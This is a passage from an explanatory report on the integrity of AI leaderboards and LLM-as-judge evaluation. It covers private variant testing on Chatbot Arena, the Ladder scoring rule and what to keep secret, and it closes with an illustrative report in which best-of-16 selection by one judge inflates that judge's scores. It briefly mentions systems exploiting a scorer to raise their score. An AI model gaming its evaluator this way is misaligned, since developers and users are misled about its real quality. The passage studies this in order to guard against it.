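Standard forms for this information have started to appear. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a checklist whose first item is whether the model graded other models' outputs directly or labelled ordinary text, because papers often leave this unclear. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes best practices for using language models as judges.

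### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead readers even when its scores come from people. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best.

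Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. To measure the advantage of testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

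The gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. But noise helps anyone who can keep the higher score. If 27 identical models each had that margin of error, the best of them would on average score about 21 points above their true level.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The live test is better evidence, though it covers only two pairs of models.

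An operator could allow private testing and still remove the luck by discarding votes cast before the release and scoring the chosen version on new ones. Real differences between the variants would remain, including how well each suits the tastes of Arena's users. Singh and colleagues want operators to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting how many private variants each company can test at a time, for example to three.

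They also found that many removals were not disclosed. The operators' official list named 47 retired models, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without their developers being told. Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry method needs enough comparisons to link all the models.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on this leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their experience submitting models. This gives them a motive to find unfairness. The motive doesn't change the counts, which anyone with the data can repeat, but it is a reason for someone with no model in the ranking to repeat them.

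In December 2024, after Cohere's researchers asked about uneven treatment, the operators had already published a policy promising to sample models consistently, although Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 in second place turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. According to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, Meta had mentioned this in the small print and had broken no explicit rule, and the operators said they would update the results.

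Operators can prevent such a mismatch by running the released model themselves. For the 2025 translation contest, Kocmi and colleagues collected outputs from many general-purpose models with published code and marked those systems in the results. They also listed exceptions to their standard settings, such as switching off one model's reasoning. The final human rankings covered only the systems people had rated, usually 18 per language pair. The others kept their automatic rank as the official result, so readers need to know which kind of rank they are seeing.

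Human votes are not a complete safeguard either. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the model in first place on Chatbot Arena by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. This means that the top two models were practically tied, but not that random errors would often change the winner, because the researchers chose those two votes for their effect. Checking 50,000 votes this way takes less than three minutes on a laptop, so operators could publish the result with every ranking.

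### Limiting what each submission reveals

Repeated submission is a problem even if every attempt is public. A developer who sees an exact score each time can keep only the changes that happened to help on this test set. Organisers often respond by rounding scores or limiting daily submissions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a score-reporting rule with a mathematical guarantee and tested it on real submissions to a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle.

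The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If $s_t$ is the actual score of submission $t$, $R_t$ the published score and $\eta$ the margin, then for scores where higher is better

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[s_t]_\eta & \text{if } s_t>R_{t-1}+\eta\\[2pt] R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $[s_t]_\eta$ is the score rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. The example uses a margin of 1 point.

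| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for a change | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | – | 71 |
| 2 | 71.8 | above 72 | 71 |
| 3 | 70.9 | above 72 | 71 |
| 4 | 72.4 | above 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.9 | above 73 | 72 |

The participant sees the same number after submissions 2 and 3 and can't tell which was better, so small gains from luck can't guide the next attempt. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good systems on 1,000 inputs, and each system's average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. The top-scoring system would score about 0.8 points too high by luck, which is less than the margin.

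The protection weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples required to keep the error below $\epsilon$ with $M$ accounts grows roughly in proportion to $M/\epsilon^3$. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many examples as one, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many. Verifying who owns each account takes much less work than writing that many new test questions.

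The Ladder deals only with overfitting to a particular test set. A system that exploits the scorer itself can easily improve its score by more than the margin. The rule also hides real improvements smaller than the margin, so it suits contests better than daily development.

### What to keep secret, and for how long

Publishing everything lets outsiders check a result, but it also gives the next developer more to tune against. Operators can avoid most of this conflict by delaying publication. The organisers of the 2025 translation contest kept the test set hidden until they needed translations of it, and later released the references, outputs and automatic scores. The operator of a permanent leaderboard can do the same by using new inputs in each round and releasing all the material from past rounds.

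Test inputs, references and the choice of outputs for human auditing are worth hiding. But a judge's prompt should be public, because hiding it barely hindered Zheng and colleagues' search and would stop outsiders from testing the judge.

Secrecy does the most harm when it applies to only some participants. On Chatbot Arena, a company that serves its own model sees every prompt users send to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask for a 20 percent share. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent.

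In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. The training may have made the model better for Arena's users, but the higher win rate is not evidence of a general improvement.

Outsiders have to trust the operator about anything it hides, so operators should also disclose who pays them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. Payment from ranked companies makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't prove favouritism. One easy check is for the operator to publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden test set in advance, which is a short code computed from the file. After the test set is released, anyone can recompute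 the hash to confirm that the file is the same.

### A sample report

The following report is for an invented news summariser, Larch 2, and its predecessor, Larch 1. All of its numbers are illustrative. Judge A and Judge B are LLM judges from different companies. The judges and the human raters all grade summaries from 1 to 10. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Item | Larch 2 compared with Larch 1 |
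|---|---|
| Change to the system | Larch 2 writes 16 candidates and keeps the one Judge A prefers |
| Other scorers used in development | ROUGE-L chose the checkpoint for both systems |
| Versions tried | 6 on development data, 1 on the test set, none withdrawn |
| Test set | 1,000 articles published after both systems were final |
| Judge A, used for selection | +0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) |
| Judge B, held out | +0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) |
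| ROUGE-2, not used for tuning | −0.3 points out of 100 (−0.8 to 0.2) |
| Human ratings, 200 random articles, 3 raters each, system names hidden | +0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32) |
| Useless systems on Judge B | Constant answer 1.3, swapped outputs 1.9, Larch 1 7.1 |
| Controlled changes on Judge B | Filler +0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05), every other sentence deleted −1.4 (−1.5 to −1.3) |
| Optimization test on Judge B, best of 1 to best of 64 | Judge B +0.60 (0.54 to 0.66), people +0.20 (0.03 to 0.37) |
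| Carry-over test: another summariser re-ranked by Judge A | Judge B +0.12 (0.06 to 0.18), people 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.17) |
| Screening | No duplicate outputs, no gaming found in 59 random outputs |
| Released | All outputs, scores, individual human ratings, judge versions and prompts |

The report supports the claim that Larch 2 is about as good as Larch 1 and may be slightly better. It doesn't support an advertised gain of 0.70, because the summaries were selected using Judge A, the same scorer that graded them. Judge B's scores aren't fully independent confirmation, because in the carry-over test, re-ranking by Judge A raised them by 0.12 with no visible change in human ratings. The same effect could explain more than half of Larch 2's 0.20 gain under Judge B.

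The verdict therefore depends on the human ratings, whose interval includes zero. If the true gain is 0.15 points, the developer would need ratings for about 400 articles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Until then, the developer can reasonably release Larch 2 but should not claim that it writes better summaries.
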